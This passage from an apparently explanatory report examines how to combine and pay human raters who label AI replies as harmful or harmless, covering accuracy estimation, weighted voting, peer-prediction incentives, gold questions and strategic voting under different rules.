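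For reply 10, Ana's and Ben's votes each multiply the odds in favour of "harmful" by 0.9/0.1 = 9. The other three votes each multiply the odds in favour of "harmless" by 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33. The combined odds are 81 to 12.7 in favour of "harmful", a probability of 86%, although the raters voted three to two for "harmless". The developer now re-estimates each rater's accuracy. The estimates for Ana and Ben rise to 0.98, because they were probably right about reply 10 as well, and those for the other three fall to 0.61. After another round, the probability that reply 10 is harmful is 99.9%. The accuracy estimates settle at 1.0 for Ana and Ben and 0.6 for the rest.

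Ten answers are weak evidence that a rater is always right. Bayesian versions of the method start with a prior belief about each rater's accuracy, which keeps small samples from producing extreme estimates such as perfect accuracy.

Ibrahim and colleagues give the conditions under which the votes determine the answer, which statisticians call identifiability. At least three raters must label enough of the same items, and each rater's answers must depend on the right answer in a way that lets the model distinguish the possible answers. Even then, the model would fit the votes equally well if it treated everyone as mostly wrong and reversed every label, so the developer must again assume that raters are mostly right. The procedure can also get stuck on a solution that isn't the best one, so the starting point matters.

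The number of unknowns grows quickly with the number of possible answers. With fifty raters and five possible answers, the confusion matrices contain 1,000 free parameters. If each rater has cast only a few votes, a simpler model with one accuracy per rater is safer.

### How a group with shared errors captures the method

Ana and Ben agreed on all ten replies. The table would look the same whether they are both excellent raters or are both copying from the same AI assistant.

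Suppose that in a large project two of the five raters copy an assistant that is right 70% of the time, and the other three work independently and are right 80% of the time. The model assumes that raters' errors are independent, so under the model two raters can always agree only if neither ever errs. The fitted model therefore uses the assistant's answers as the truth and puts the accuracy of the three independent raters at 62%, the rate at which they agree with the assistant. Its labels are right 70% of the time, compared with 84.8% for a simple majority and 80% for any one of the independent raters.

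Misleading items can make the method overestimate raters' accuracy. The raters in the earlier example are all 78% accurate, but the method estimates their accuracy at about 87%. It also produces the same labels as a majority vote in this example.

Ibrahim and colleagues describe a variant for raters who fall into groups. It sorts raters by how strongly their answers correlate, estimates one joint answer for each group, and then combines the groups' answers. In simulations with 80 raters in four groups, this was more accurate than applying the ordinary method to all the raters at once. The variant should help when only some raters copy the assistant, but not when all of them share the same blind spot, because there is then no group without it to compare against.

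### When each item has only one vote

Some chatbots occasionally show a user two replies to her own question and ask which she prefers. Nobody else votes on that pair, and the company can't insert a gold question because it doesn't choose what users ask. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose taking the two replies from different models, one stronger than the other. A careful user should prefer the stronger model's replies more often, while someone who clicks at random will choose each model half the time. In their formula,

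P(user picks the stronger model) = ½ + η(μ − ½).

Here μ is the share of comparisons that the stronger model would win if users judged carefully, and η is the user's attentiveness, from 0 to 1. If μ is 0.7 and a user picks the stronger model in 55 of 100 comparisons, her estimated η is 0.25. But with only 100 comparisons, any value from 0 to about 0.74 is plausible.

A user's choices alone can't determine both η and μ. A user who picks the stronger model 60% of the time may be fully attentive with μ at 0.6, or mostly careless with η at 0.2 and μ at 1. Cai and Li suggest asking experts to judge a few tens of comparisons to estimate μ. Fifty comparisons would leave a margin of error of about 13 points, which is large when μ is only 20 points above one half. A user may also look careless because she likes the weaker model's style, or because that model handles her kind of question well.

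### Weighting votes by their log-odds

Once the developer has estimates of accuracy, she can give better raters more influence. Suppose errors are independent and both answers are equally likely beforehand. Each vote then multiplies the odds by p/(1 − p), as in the earlier rule for buying further votes. Taking logarithms turns multiplication into addition, so each vote should count with a weight of

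w = ln(p / (1 − p)),

and the answer with the larger total wins. If one answer is more common, the developer adds the logarithm of its prior odds to its total.

In the earlier example with raters at 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, a simple majority was right only 79.2% of the time. The raters' weights are 2.20, 0.41 and 0.41. The two weaker raters have a combined weight of 0.81, so the weighted vote always follows the best rater and is right 90% of the time. Six raters at 0.6 would all have to agree to overrule her. Two raters at 0.75 have weights of 1.10 each, which add up to her weight, so two added raters must each be more than 75% accurate to improve on a rater at 0.9.

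A rater who is right half the time gets no weight, and one who is right less often gets a negative weight, because her "harmful" label is evidence that the item is harmless. Singer and colleagues give an upper bound on the error of this rule, in which a rater with accuracy p contributes a factor of 2√(p(1 − p)). The factor is 0.6 for a rater with accuracy 0.9 and 0.98 for one with accuracy 0.6, so one rater at 0.9 lowers the bound as much as 25 raters at 0.6.

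A rater needs two weights, one for each possible vote, if she recognises one kind of reply better than the other. Suppose three raters are each right on 95% of harmless replies and 65% of harmful ones, and half of all replies are harmful. A "harmful" vote multiplies the odds of harm by 0.65/0.05 = 13, while a "harmless" vote divides them by only 0.95/0.35, or about 2.7. If one rater votes "harmful" and two vote "harmless", the reply has a 64% probability of being harmful. Labelling a reply harmful if any rater votes "harmful" is right 90.7% of the time, compared with 85.6% for the majority vote.

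Estimated weights can be badly wrong. A rater who gets all 20 gold questions right has an estimated accuracy of 1 and so an infinite weight, which means the other raters could not outvote her. Adding one imaginary right answer and one imaginary wrong answer to her record reduces the weight to about 3.

Weights also don't remove a bias that all the raters share. Suppose each of nine equally accurate raters marks 50% of one group's posts as harmful and 60% of another's, although the two groups' posts are equally harmful. The majority vote marks 50% and 73%, so the gap grows from 10 points to 23. Singer and colleagues describe majority voting as accumulating bias in small crowds whose members are biased in the same direction.

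### When a simple majority is as good as any rule

Purificato and colleagues compared majority voting with the best possible rule, which uses the raters' true error rates and the true share of each answer. They proved that for a two-answer question and an odd number of independent raters, all with the same accuracy p on both answers, the two rules agree on every item exactly when the share of each answer is between 1 − p and p. For example, if raters with p = 0.8 judge whether replies are harmful, the rules agree on every reply only if between 20% and 80% of replies are harmful.

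A majority may rest on a lead of one vote, which isn't enough if the prior odds against that answer are higher than p/(1 − p), where p is each rater's accuracy. When 3.66% of replies are harmful, the prior odds against a reply being harmful are 26 to 1, and a one-vote lead at p = 0.8 favours "harmful" by only 4 to 1. A majority of three is right on 89.6% of replies, fewer than the 96.3% a developer would get by labelling everything harmless. The most accurate rule is to label a reply harmful only if all three raters do, which is right 97.4% of the time. But this rule misses nearly half of the harmful replies, while the majority misses about a tenth, so a developer worried about harm might still prefer the majority.

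The majority vote can be optimal even when raters differ in accuracy. If both answers are equally common and three raters are independent, the majority is optimal unless the best rater's weight exceeds the other two weights combined. It is optimal for accuracies of 0.65, 0.7 and 0.75, but not for 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. Purificato and colleagues also prove results for raters whose error rates vary slightly and for some mixtures of two kinds of rater. They show that a developer can often check the condition with estimated accuracies, but the strict version of their check, which comes with a guarantee, often rejects cases where the majority is optimal.

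On real data, other methods often do better. Ibrahim and colleagues report these results for three datasets of yes-or-no labels from Mechanical Turk:

| Dataset | Items | Raters | Majority correct | Dawid–Skene correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC | 19,033 | 762 | 65.2% | 70.0% |
| Bluebird | 108 | 39 | 78.7% | 88.0% |
| RTE | 800 | 164 | 89.7% | 92.8% |

More elaborate methods can be less accurate than a majority vote. On the RTE dataset, the majority vote was wrong on 10.3% of items, while two of the alternatives were wrong on 39.8% and 49.1%.

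On a dataset with 20 votes per item and two equally common answers, Purificato and colleagues found that the majority was right on 94.2% of items and that none of the seven other methods did better. On a similar dataset with five votes per item, the majority was right on 88.7% of items and the best alternative on 91.7%. The supposedly optimal rule was right on only 89.1%, probably because the team had to estimate it from error rates averaged across all raters, which ignored the differences between them.

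The Dawid–Skene results are hard to believe. The method was right on 50.2% of items in the five-vote dataset and 10.3% in a dataset with ten possible answers, about what random guessing would achieve. On another dataset it was the most accurate method, at 94.0% compared with 90.5% for the majority vote. The low scores seem more likely to come from a fault in the software or its settings than from a weakness of the method, given how well it did in the other comparison.

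A developer can compare these methods herself without collecting more votes, because they all use the same ones. She sets aside some items with expert answers, applies each method and counts its errors on those items. If the weighted labels differ from the majority labels on only a few items, she can send just those to an expert.

### Letting unsure raters abstain

Giving a weak rater no weight has the same effect as asking her not to vote. *Epistemic Filtering and Collective Hallucination* (Karge, 2026) proves a version of Condorcet's theorem in which voters decide whether to abstain. Each voter first does practice tasks and learns after each one whether she was right. She then calculates the probability that her accuracy is above one half, and votes only if this probability exceeds a threshold. If she starts with no opinion about her accuracy and gets three practice tasks right and two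 wrong, the probability is 66%. She would vote if the threshold were 50% and abstain if it were 75%.

By the theorem, the majority's accuracy approaches 1 as the group grows if two conditions hold besides independence. The average accuracy of all members, including those who abstain, must stay above one half by a fixed margin, and every member with an accuracy of at least one half must have some minimum chance of voting. A group in which everyone votes needs the same average accuracy, so the theorem by itself doesn't show that abstaining helps.

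Karge's simulations show that screening voters with practice tasks can improve the majority vote. Half the voters had an accuracy of 35% and half had 75%, and each had 19 practice tasks. With a threshold of 50%, a voter must get at least ten tasks right to take part, which about 99% of the stronger voters and 9% of the weaker ones do. This raises the average accuracy of the votes cast from 55% to 72%, and the accuracy of a majority of five such votes from 59% to 86%.

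Karge also found that too strict a threshold does harm. At a 99% threshold, a voter must get 15 of 19 tasks right, and fewer than half of the stronger voters do. In a labelling project, each item has only a few raters, so the developer also has to pay someone else to label the item whenever a rater abstains.

Voters in this model judge their general ability rather than their confidence about each item, so a rater who is right on 78% of practice tasks will vote on the bleach reply even if she knows nothing about chlorine gas. An "unsure" button on each item could help. Suppose 30% of raters know that the mixture is dangerous and 70% don't. If more than four in seven of those who don't know press "unsure", most of the remaining votes will be right. But the reply is calm and well written, so these raters may not see any reason to press the button.

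## Paying raters so that they report what they see

The methods for estimating accuracy treat each vote as a report of the rater's private signal, but pay can give her a reason to vote differently. The simplest way to reward good work without gold questions is output agreement, which pays a rater when her answer matches another rater's. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2025) traces it to an online game from 2004, in which two players labelled the same image and scored if their labels matched. Lehmann calls such schemes disguised guessing games, because players earn most by guessing the majority's opinion. A player who recognises an Iberian lynx is more likely to score by writing "lynx", since few other players will know the species.

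### Why "harmless" can pay better than the truth

Suppose 10% of replies are harmful, and raters judge both harmful and harmless replies correctly 80% of the time, with independent errors. For each reply, a rater earns 10 cents if her vote matches that of one randomly chosen peer.

Among 1,000 replies, her signal indicates harm on 260, made up of 80 of the 100 harmful replies and 180 of the 900 harmless ones. When she sees harm, the probability that the reply really is harmful is therefore only 80/260, or about 0.308. If her peer votes honestly, he will vote "harmful" with probability

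0.308 × 0.8 + 0.692 × 0.2 = 0.385.

So voting "harmful" earns her 3.8 cents on average, and voting "harmless" earns 6.2 cents. "Harmless" is also the better vote when her signal indicates no harm. Over 1,000 replies, she can expect $68 if she reports her signals and $74 if she always votes "harmless" without reading them.

If all the raters reason this way, each earns $100 and the agreement rate rises from 68% to 100%. Their labels are right on 90% of replies, slightly more than the 89.6% that a majority vote of three honest raters would get. But the honest majority catches 89.6% of the harmful replies, while the raters who always vote "harmless" catch none. A developer who tracks only agreement and overall accuracy would think the labels had improved.

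The problem arises here because harmful replies are rare. If raters err independently and have the same accuracy p on harmful and harmless replies, honest votes pay best only if the share of harmful replies is between 1 − p and p. Outside that range, a rater whose signal indicates the rarer answer still expects her peer to give the more common one. Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett (2016) also note in *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* that a rater may believe she is in the minority even after seeing her signal, so rewarding agreement isn't enough to make her report it.

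Shared errors can make honest votes unprofitable even when harm is common. A rater who knows that bleach and vinegar produce chlorine gas is sure that the cleaning tip is harmful. But if 70% of her colleagues don't know this and vote "harmless", she matches a random peer 70% of the time by voting "harmless" too. Output agreement therefore pays her less for voting honestly, even though the panel needs her knowledge.

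### How a threshold drifts until everyone gives the same answer

Output agreement can fail even when both answers are common, because raters' impressions come in degrees while the form offers only "yes" and "no". *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (Frongillo, Kash and Monroe, 2025) models each impression as a number x. If raters are judging harm, a higher x means that the reply looks more dangerous. Each x is the sum of a random part shared by all raters of the reply and a random part specific to each rater, both drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The developer announces a threshold, and raters are supposed to vote "harmful" if x is above it.

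Suppose the threshold is 0.1. If a rater knew only that her impression was above it, she would expect a peer's to be above it too with probability 0.64. If she knew only that hers was below it, she would expect a peer's to be below it with probability 0.69. The standard analysis assumes that raters know only which side of the threshold their impressions fall on, so it concludes that they can expect to earn more by voting honestly.

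But a rater with x = 0.11 can also use her own impression to predict her peer's. Only half the variation in impressions is common to all raters, so her best guess of her peer's impression is half of hers, 0.055. That is below the threshold of 0.1, so her peer will vote "harmless" slightly more than half the time. She should therefore vote "harmless" as well, against the developer's instructions. Once raters just above 0.1 switch, the threshold in use rises, and raters just above the new threshold have the same reason to switch. In the paper's illustration, the threshold rises from 0.1 to 0.13 and then to 0.16.

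G(τ) is the probability that a peer's impression is below τ when the rater's own impression is exactly τ. A finite threshold τ can be an equilibrium, meaning that no rater gains by departing from it while the others keep to it, only if G(τ) = ½. Otherwise a rater whose impression is exactly τ strictly prefers one of the votes. Raters with impressions just above and just below τ prefer that same vote, so those on one side gain by departing from the threshold. If a more dangerous impression always makes a rater more confident that her peer will vote "harmful", then every finite τ with G(τ) = ½ is an equilibrium. It is also always an equilibrium for everyone to vote "harmless" or for everyone to vote "harmful".

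In the bell-curve model, G(τ) equals ½ only at τ = 0, and this equilibrium is unstable because G rises with τ. If the threshold is slightly above 0, a borderline rater expects "harmless" votes, which pushes the threshold higher. If it is slightly below 0, the rater expects "harmful" votes, which pushes it lower. The two equilibria with unanimous votes are stable. Since no developer can hit τ = 0 exactly, Frongillo and colleagues conclude that in this example output agreement goes "from useful to entirely useless".

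The speed of the drift depends on how quickly raters adapt. In this model, a rater's best threshold is always twice the one her peers use. If 30% of raters move to their best threshold in each round, the average grows by 30% a round:

| Round | Average threshold | Share of replies above it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 47% |
| 5 | 0.37 | 40% |
| 10 | 1.38 | 16% |
| 15 | 5.12 | 0.01% |

These predictions assume that raters learn which votes earn bonuses and change their votes accordingly. Raters who never see their bonuses broken down by item might drift very slowly or not at all. The drift would also be hard to notice early on, because "harmful" votes would become only slightly less common while agreement kept rising.

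### Paying for informative agreement

Economists have designed other payment rules that compare raters with one another, known collectively as peer prediction. The original version, from 2005, treats a rater's vote as a forecast of her peer's vote and pays her according to how good the forecast was. In the example, a "harmful" vote implies a 38.5% chance that the peer votes "harmful", and a "harmless" vote implies a 21.6% chance. With a standard formula for scoring forecasts, the Brier rule, the payments are:

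| Her vote | Peer votes "harmful" | Peer votes "harmless" |
|---|---|---|
| "Harmful" | 0.24 | 0.70 |
| "Harmless" | −0.23 | 0.91 |

If a rater's signal indicates harm and her peer is honest, she earns 0.53 on average by voting "harmful" and 0.47 by voting "harmless", so honesty now pays. But honest raters earn an average of 0.63 per item, while raters who all vote "harmless" earn 0.91, so raters have a strong reason to coordinate on "harmless" regardless of what they see. Kong and colleagues prove that, for questions with two possible answers, a developer can adjust the payments so that honesty pays more than any other equilibrium. But the developer must know beforehand how likely each signal is and how strongly raters' signals are related, and usually knows neither on a new labelling project.

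Dasgupta and Ghosh proposed a rule in 2013 that doesn't require this knowledge. The rater earns 1 if her vote matches her peer's vote on the same item, and loses 1 if it matches the peer's vote on an unrelated item that she didn't label. The deduction cancels what she could expect to earn from chance agreement.

An honest peer votes "harmful" on 26% of replies and "harmless" on 74%. For a rater who sees harm, the expected payments are

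voting "harmful": 0.385 − 0.26 = +0.125

voting "harmless": 0.615 − 0.74 = −0.125.

If her signal indicates no harm, voting "harmless" earns her +0.044 and voting "harmful" earns her −0.044, so she earns the most by reporting her signal, whichever it is. If everyone always votes "harmless", each rater gains 1 for the match and loses 1 for the chance match, so she earns nothing.

Honest work also earns little under this rule. The payment for each item is −1, 0 or 1, and an honest rater averages only 0.065 per item. Over 100 items she would expect 6.5, with a standard deviation of about 6.2, so she has roughly a one-in-seven chance of ending below zero. The developer could add a fixed fee to keep her pay positive, but the bonus would still depend heavily on luck unless she labelled many hundreds of items.

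With graded impressions, the rule corrects the drift, but the developer can no longer choose the threshold. A threshold τ can now last only if G(τ) equals F(τ), the share of all impressions below τ. At a threshold of 0.1, a borderline rater expects her peer to vote "harmless" with probability 0.516, but peers vote "harmless" on 52.8% of all items. Since she expects a "harmless" vote to be less likely than usual on this item, voting "harmful" pays better. The threshold therefore moves back towards 0 and stays there.

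A threshold of 0 means that raters call half of all replies harmful. If the developer had announced a threshold that flagged only the most dangerous 10%, raters would gradually depart from it until they flagged half. Frongillo and colleagues found the same equilibria for two more complicated payment rules. In simulations with lopsided distributions, the lasting threshold moved towards the longer tail. They propose letting raters answer "low", "medium" or "high" and then converting the answers to "yes" or "no". In the bell-curve model, this gives the developer more thresholds to choose from.

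Raters can also coordinate on something other than harm. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016) notes that voting on a shared but unintended cue may pay better than honest reporting. For example, if all raters vote "harmful" on the longer half of replies, they always match, compared with half the time by chance. Each earns 0.5 per item, nearly eight times the honest rate, but the labels record length instead of harm. Raters might converge on an obvious feature like this without conspiring, by noticing what pays. Reversing every label pays the same as honesty, though raters would have little reason to do it.

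### What happened when people were paid this way

In 2014 Gao and colleagues tested peer prediction on Mechanical Turk. According to Lehmann, participants played many rounds in which they received one of two signals and reported one of two answers. They could see what each combination of answers would pay, and they quickly began to coordinate on untruthful answers that paid more. A comparison group with fixed pay reported its signals more truthfully.

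The game differed from labelling work in ways that favoured fixed pay. Participants only had to pass on a signal, whereas a rater must read carefully to get one, and fixed pay gives her no financial reason to bother. Participants also had many rounds to learn to coordinate. Kong and colleagues add that the researchers told participants only the payoffs, while a real employer would also encourage raters to be truthful. According to *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, experimenters disagree about how much this kind of coordination matters in practice, but there is compelling evidence that it matters.

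A later experiment by Karger and colleagues (2021), with more encouraging results, gave ten forecasting tasks to 1,284 people on Prolific. Participants received fixed pay, pay for accuracy, or pay for matching the forecasts of a separate team with an excellent record. Those paid for matching were significantly more accurate than those on fixed pay, and about as accurate as those paid for accuracy. Lehmann thinks participants may have assumed that the expert team would be close to the truth. If so, a developer might get better votes by paying raters to match a chemist's answer than by paying them to match each other. But a rater who knew something she expected the chemist to miss would still have a reason to hide it.

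Experiments on the Bayesian Truth Serum are harder to interpret. This rule pays people more for "surprisingly popular" answers, which are those that turn out more common than participants predicted. Most of the studies didn't explain the rule and only told participants that honesty would maximise their pay. In an experiment by Weaver and Prelec (2013), people donated 44% of their earnings when the donation was real, and said they would donate 77% when it was hypothetical. A third group, which was told that honesty paid best, said they would donate 47%.

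Lehmann points out that such results show the effect of announcing that honesty pays best, which works whether or not the developer ever applies the payment rule. The announcement may also be false, since honesty pays best only if other participants are honest and the theory's assumptions hold. Weaver and Prelec left the announcement out of one version of their survey and showed participants their scores after each question. Participants claimed to recognise fewer made-up names as the survey went on, which suggests that they learned from the payments themselves.

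Other studies found smaller effects or none. Baillon and colleagues (2022) found no difference in answers about health, well-being and language knowledge between people given the announcement and people given fixed pay, although the first group was slightly less likely to leave a preselected answer in place. Lehmann reviewed more than 25 payment rules and concluded that the evidence is too sparse and weak to recommend using them yet.

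### Anticipating the group without seeing its votes

Raters may try to match the majority even if nobody pays them to. *The Ordinal Annotation Game* (Pinitas, 2026) proposes a model in which each rater imagines how the group would answer and weighs the benefit of agreeing against the effort of changing her answer. Raters never see each other's votes, and the researcher works out the majority afterwards. Pinitas presents the model as a way of thinking about the problem and doesn't fit it to data.

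The data come from two existing sets of ratings that people made by turning a mouse wheel while they watched or listened. In one, 20 people tracked changes in the intensity of a colour or the pitch of a tone. In the other, five researchers tracked how engaging the action was in clips from 30 video games. Software converted each recording of the ratings into a series of labels: "up", "down" or "no change".

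Pinitas compared how often each rater's label changed with how often she agreed with the majority. The more often a rater's label changed, the more she agreed with the majority on colour (a slope of 0.63) and pitch (0.57), and the less she agreed on engagement (about −0.98). He interprets this to mean that changes in colour and pitch are obvious to everyone, whereas raters who often change their engagement labels follow criteria that the others don't share.

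That interpretation is plausible, but raters who reported their own impressions without anticipating the group could produce the same pattern, and the study neither varied pay nor asked raters what they expected others to say. Part of the negative slope is also built into the measure, because a rater whose rating changes while most others' stay the same is in the minority by definition. Pinitas argues that this can't explain why the slope is positive for colour and pitch, which went through the same processing. But the materials and the groups of raters also differed, and he calls the result an association. A direct test would be to ask raters to predict the majority's answer, then check whether they vote for that prediction when it conflicts with their own impression.

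### Bonuses on gold questions

A developer can avoid most of these problems by paying raters for matching known answers, because other raters' votes then have no effect on the bonus. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) studies a contract with a fixed base payment and a bonus for raters who do well enough on gold questions, whose answers are already known. In the paper's model, the rater knows the contract and chooses how much care to take, which the developer can't observe. Taking care requires effort, and she dislikes uncertain pay.

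More gold questions make the test more precise, but they also let raters work out how little care is enough. Suppose the bonus requires 80 right answers out of 100. A rater with 90% accuracy earns it about 99.9% of the time. If she relaxes until her accuracy is 87%, she still earns it about 98% of the time. The company can raise the threshold to keep her at 90%, but then she sometimes misses the bonus by bad luck. With n gold questions, this risk shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(n log n), so going from 100 questions to 1,000 reduces it by a factor of about four. The risk would shrink exponentially if raters' care were fixed.

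Liu, Cai and colleagues conclude that gold questions should have clear answers and look like ordinary items, or raters will recognize them and make an effort only on those. They pick candidates from the pairs of replies on which a reward model is most certain. When they checked the most certain tenth of pairs in six datasets, the model's choice matched the recorded human preference more than 90% of the time in most of the datasets. Experts should still review these answers, as the paper suggests. A reward model trained on labels from raters who had never heard of chlorine gas could be confidently wrong about the cleaning tip, and the rater who knew better would lose her bonus.

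The team tried the method with 90 people on Prolific, who each chose the safer reply in nine pairs. Two of the nine were gold questions, and anyone who got both right received a bonus worth half the base payment. Half the participants saw gold questions that looked like the rest, while the other half saw gold questions that contained an instruction to select a particular reply.

| Type of gold question | Accuracy on other items, passed | Accuracy on other items, failed |
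|---|---|---|
| Looks like an ordinary item | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| Contains an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% |

The hidden questions separated careful raters from careless ones by 11 percentage points, and the obvious questions did so by 7. The 4-point difference could easily be chance, because each version had only 45 raters, who each answered seven other questions. Everyone was offered the bonus, so the experiment tests how well gold questions identify good raters but can't show whether the bonus improved anyone's work.

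The mix of answers among the gold questions also matters. If 10% of the gold questions are harmful, a rater with p = 0.8 who sees harm has a 31% chance of being right if she votes "harmful" and a 69% chance if she votes "harmless". A bonus for right answers would then encourage her to vote "harmless", just as output agreement did. If half the gold questions are harmful, the chance that "harmful" is right rises to 80%. The developer should therefore balance the answers and tell raters that they are balanced.

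### Bonuses for consistency

Questions of taste have no known answers to pay for. For these, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, suggest showing a rater some pairs of replies twice and rewarding her for choosing the same reply both times. They assume that she judges a share η of pairs carefully and flips a coin on the rest. Even a careful rater sometimes changes her mind, which they represent with a number δ between 0 and 1. The two answers then match with probability

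½ + η(1 − δ)/2.

They compare this with having an expert judge the same pairs. The rater matches the expert with probability ½ + ηc/2, where c measures how predictably the expert and careful raters choose the same reply. If 90% of careful raters prefer reply A and the expert has a 90% chance of choosing it, then c = 4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.64. If both figures are 60%, c is only 0.04, and a perfectly careful rater matches the expert 52% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin flip.

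To distinguish a rater who is always careful from one who is careful 80% of the time, with a 5% chance of error in each direction, the developer needs about 440 expert judgements per rater when c = 0.64. With repeated pairs and δ = 0.02, she needs about 50. Liu, Wang and colleagues estimate that, even under optimistic assumptions, experts would have to check 100 to 500 items per rater on three of the four preference datasets they examined. They consider that infeasible for a rater who labels 1,000 pairs a week.

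These comparisons are calculations on existing data with assumed values of δ, and the paper's main analysis includes no trial with paid raters. A δ of 0.02 may be far too low. In the small repeat test from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants preferred the same reply 68% of the time after three days. If they were all careful, δ was 0.64, and even a perfect rater would be only 18 percentage points more consistent than a coin flip. Expert checks would then be more informative than repeats on pairs with c = 0.64, but still less informative on close calls.

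A reward for consistency also gives raters a new shortcut, because someone who always chooses the longer reply is perfectly consistent without reading either one. The model leaves this out because its careless raters click at random. Swapping the two replies' positions the second time catches a rater who always chooses the one on the left, but not one who always chooses the longer one. Gold questions in which the shorter reply is clearly better would catch that rater.

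The paper also compares two ways of paying for consistency. A developer could pay one lump sum to raters who give the same answer on, say, at least 45 of 50 repeats, or a small amount for every match. Liu, Wang and colleagues measure how much worse off the developer is under each scheme than if it could observe raters' care directly. With n repeats, this loss shrinks in proportion to 1/n under payment per match and to 1/√(n log n) under a lump sum. Going from 100 repeats to 200 halves the loss in the first case and reduces it by about a third in the second. Paying per match also means that one unlucky answer can't cost a rater her whole bonus.

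### When disagreement can cost a rater her job

It is unclear how often labelling firms penalise raters for disagreeing with each other. Liu, Cai and colleagues write that the industry relies on an honour code or cumbersome checks by experts, and Liu, Wang and colleagues write that expert checks are its main method. Liu, Cai and colleagues also quote a Reddit post by someone who claimed to have earned almost $2,000 on Outlier, a labelling platform. The poster said that people who tried to cheat then complained that they "got kicked off and didn't get paid". This is one person's account, and the poster didn't explain how the platform identified cheating.

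A dismissal rule can have the same effect as output agreement even if every rater receives a flat fee. Suppose a contractor removes raters who agree with their colleagues on less than 70% of items. In the example with 10% harmful replies, an honest rater agrees with honest colleagues on 68% of items and would probably lose her job, while a rater who always votes "harmless" agrees with them on 74% and would probably keep his. The developer should therefore ask the contractor what triggers a warning or dismissal, and have an expert review a rater's dissenting votes before anyone treats them as mistakes.

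## Setting the voting rule when raters care about the result

A rater can have a reason to vote against her private signal even if her pay doesn't depend on her vote. Suppose three raters judge whether a reply is harmful, the developer stores the majority's answer as the label, and all three want the label to be right. A rater's vote is pivotal, meaning that it decides the label, only if the other two disagree. She should therefore vote as though they had disagreed, and their disagreement would be evidence about the reply.

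Austen-Smith and Banks (1996) showed in *Information Aggregation, Rationality, and the Condorcet Jury Theorem* that this reasoning undermines most proofs of Condorcet's theorem. Those proofs assume that people vote sincerely, each as she would if she alone decided. In their model, sincere voting by everyone is generally not an equilibrium, even though all voters want the same thing, because some voter could make the group more accurate by voting differently.

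### What a split between the others implies

Suppose half of all replies are harmful, and raters err independently. Harmful replies look harmful to a rater 90% of the time, while harmless ones look harmless only 60% of the time, perhaps because many of them mention chemicals or knives. A rater deciding alone should vote "harmful" if she sees harm, since the reply is then harmful with probability 0.9/(0.9 + 0.4), or 69%. If she sees no harm, she should vote "harmless". Her sincere vote is therefore also informative, and it is right 75% of the time.

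If three raters vote this way, the majority is right on 97.2% of harmful replies and 64.8% of harmless ones, or 81% overall.

One of these raters now asks when her vote matters. The other two split on 18% of harmful replies (2 × 0.9 × 0.1) and on 48% of harmless ones (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). The probability that they split and she sees harm is

0.5 × 0.18 × 0.9 = 0.081 with a harmful reply

0.5 × 0.48 × 0.4 = 0.096 with a harmless reply.

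When a rater's vote decides the label, the reply is more likely to be harmless than harmful, even if it looks harmful to her, so she should always vote "harmless".

This happens because the two possible signals differ in strength. A signal of harm multiplies the odds that the reply is harmful by 0.9/0.4 = 2.25. A signal of no harm divides them by 0.6/0.1 = 6, because harmful replies rarely look harmless. If the others split, the one signal of no harm outweighs the two signals of harm, and the odds that the reply is harmful are 2.25 × 2.25 / 6 = 0.84, slightly worse than even.

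If she alone always votes "harmless", the group's accuracy rises from 0.81 to 0.825, a gain of 0.015 (0.096 minus 0.081). But the other two raters could reason the same way. If all three always vote "harmless", they are right only on the harmless replies, and accuracy falls to 0.5. None of them can then raise it alone, because a single "harmful" vote doesn't change the majority.

The developer can avoid this problem by labeling a reply harmful only if all three raters vote "harmful". With informative votes, this rule correctly labels 72.9% of harmful replies and 93.6% of harmless ones, or 83.25% overall. A rater's vote now matters only if both of the others voted "harmful". In that case, the odds that the reply is harmful are 11.4 to 1 if the rater also sees harm and 0.84 to 1 if she doesn't, so she does best to report what she sees either way.

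Austen-Smith and Banks found that when raters are equally accurate, informative voting is an equilibrium exactly when the rule makes the best use of informative votes. A developer can therefore look for the most accurate rule without modelling the raters' reasoning separately.

In this example, the most accurate rule also needs few votes. One "harmless" vote is enough to label a reply harmless, so the developer can collect votes one at a time and stop at the first "harmless", which takes 2.1 votes per reply on average. Calling in a third rater only when the first two disagree, which saved votes in an earlier example, would waste a vote here, because the reply should be labelled harmless whatever the third rater says.

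In some common cases, pivotal reasoning gives raters no reason to misreport under simple majority voting. If an odd number of raters are equally accurate on harmful and harmless replies, a pivotal rater knows that the other votes are evenly split, so she learns nothing from them. If her accuracy is p, she should report her signal as long as each answer's share of the items is between 1 − p and p, the range in which Purificato and colleagues found majority voting to be optimal.

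### McLennan's reply

McLennan answered Austen-Smith and Banks in 1998, in *Consequences of the Condorcet Jury Theorem for Beneficial Information Aggregation by Rational Agents*. He pointed out that when all raters want only the right label, sincere voting fails to be an equilibrium only if the group can do better by voting another way. The most accurate plan for how each rater votes is an equilibrium, because no rater can improve accuracy by departing from it. If she could, the plan with her change would be the more accurate one.

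Raters could all vote informatively, so the best equilibrium is at least as accurate as informative voting. If the majority of a large group is almost certain to be right when raters vote informatively, there is also an equilibrium in which it is almost certain to be right when they vote strategically.

In the example with a simple majority, under the best plan one rater always votes "harmless" and the other two report their signals, which gives an accuracy of 0.825. But the raters must agree on who ignores her signal. Raters who have never met might all follow the same plan instead, and the best such plan is to vote "harmful" on about 98% of the replies that look harmful to them. This gives an accuracy of 0.8105, barely better than the 0.81 from informative voting.

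McLennan's argument shows that a good equilibrium exists, but not that raters will find it. Everyone voting "harmless" is also an equilibrium. Nor does the argument make a bad voting rule good, since even the best equilibrium under that rule may be poor.

### Why a veto can let more harmful replies through

A cautious developer might release a reply only if every rater passes it. Some labelling projects give each rater a similar veto. NVIDIA's team, for instance, dropped a pair of responses if any rater declared neither one valid. Suppose half of all replies are harmful, and raters judge harmful and harmless replies correctly 70% of the time, with independent errors. If three raters each vote according to their own judgement of the reply, only 0.3³, or 2.7%, of harmful replies get through. With six raters, 0.07% do.

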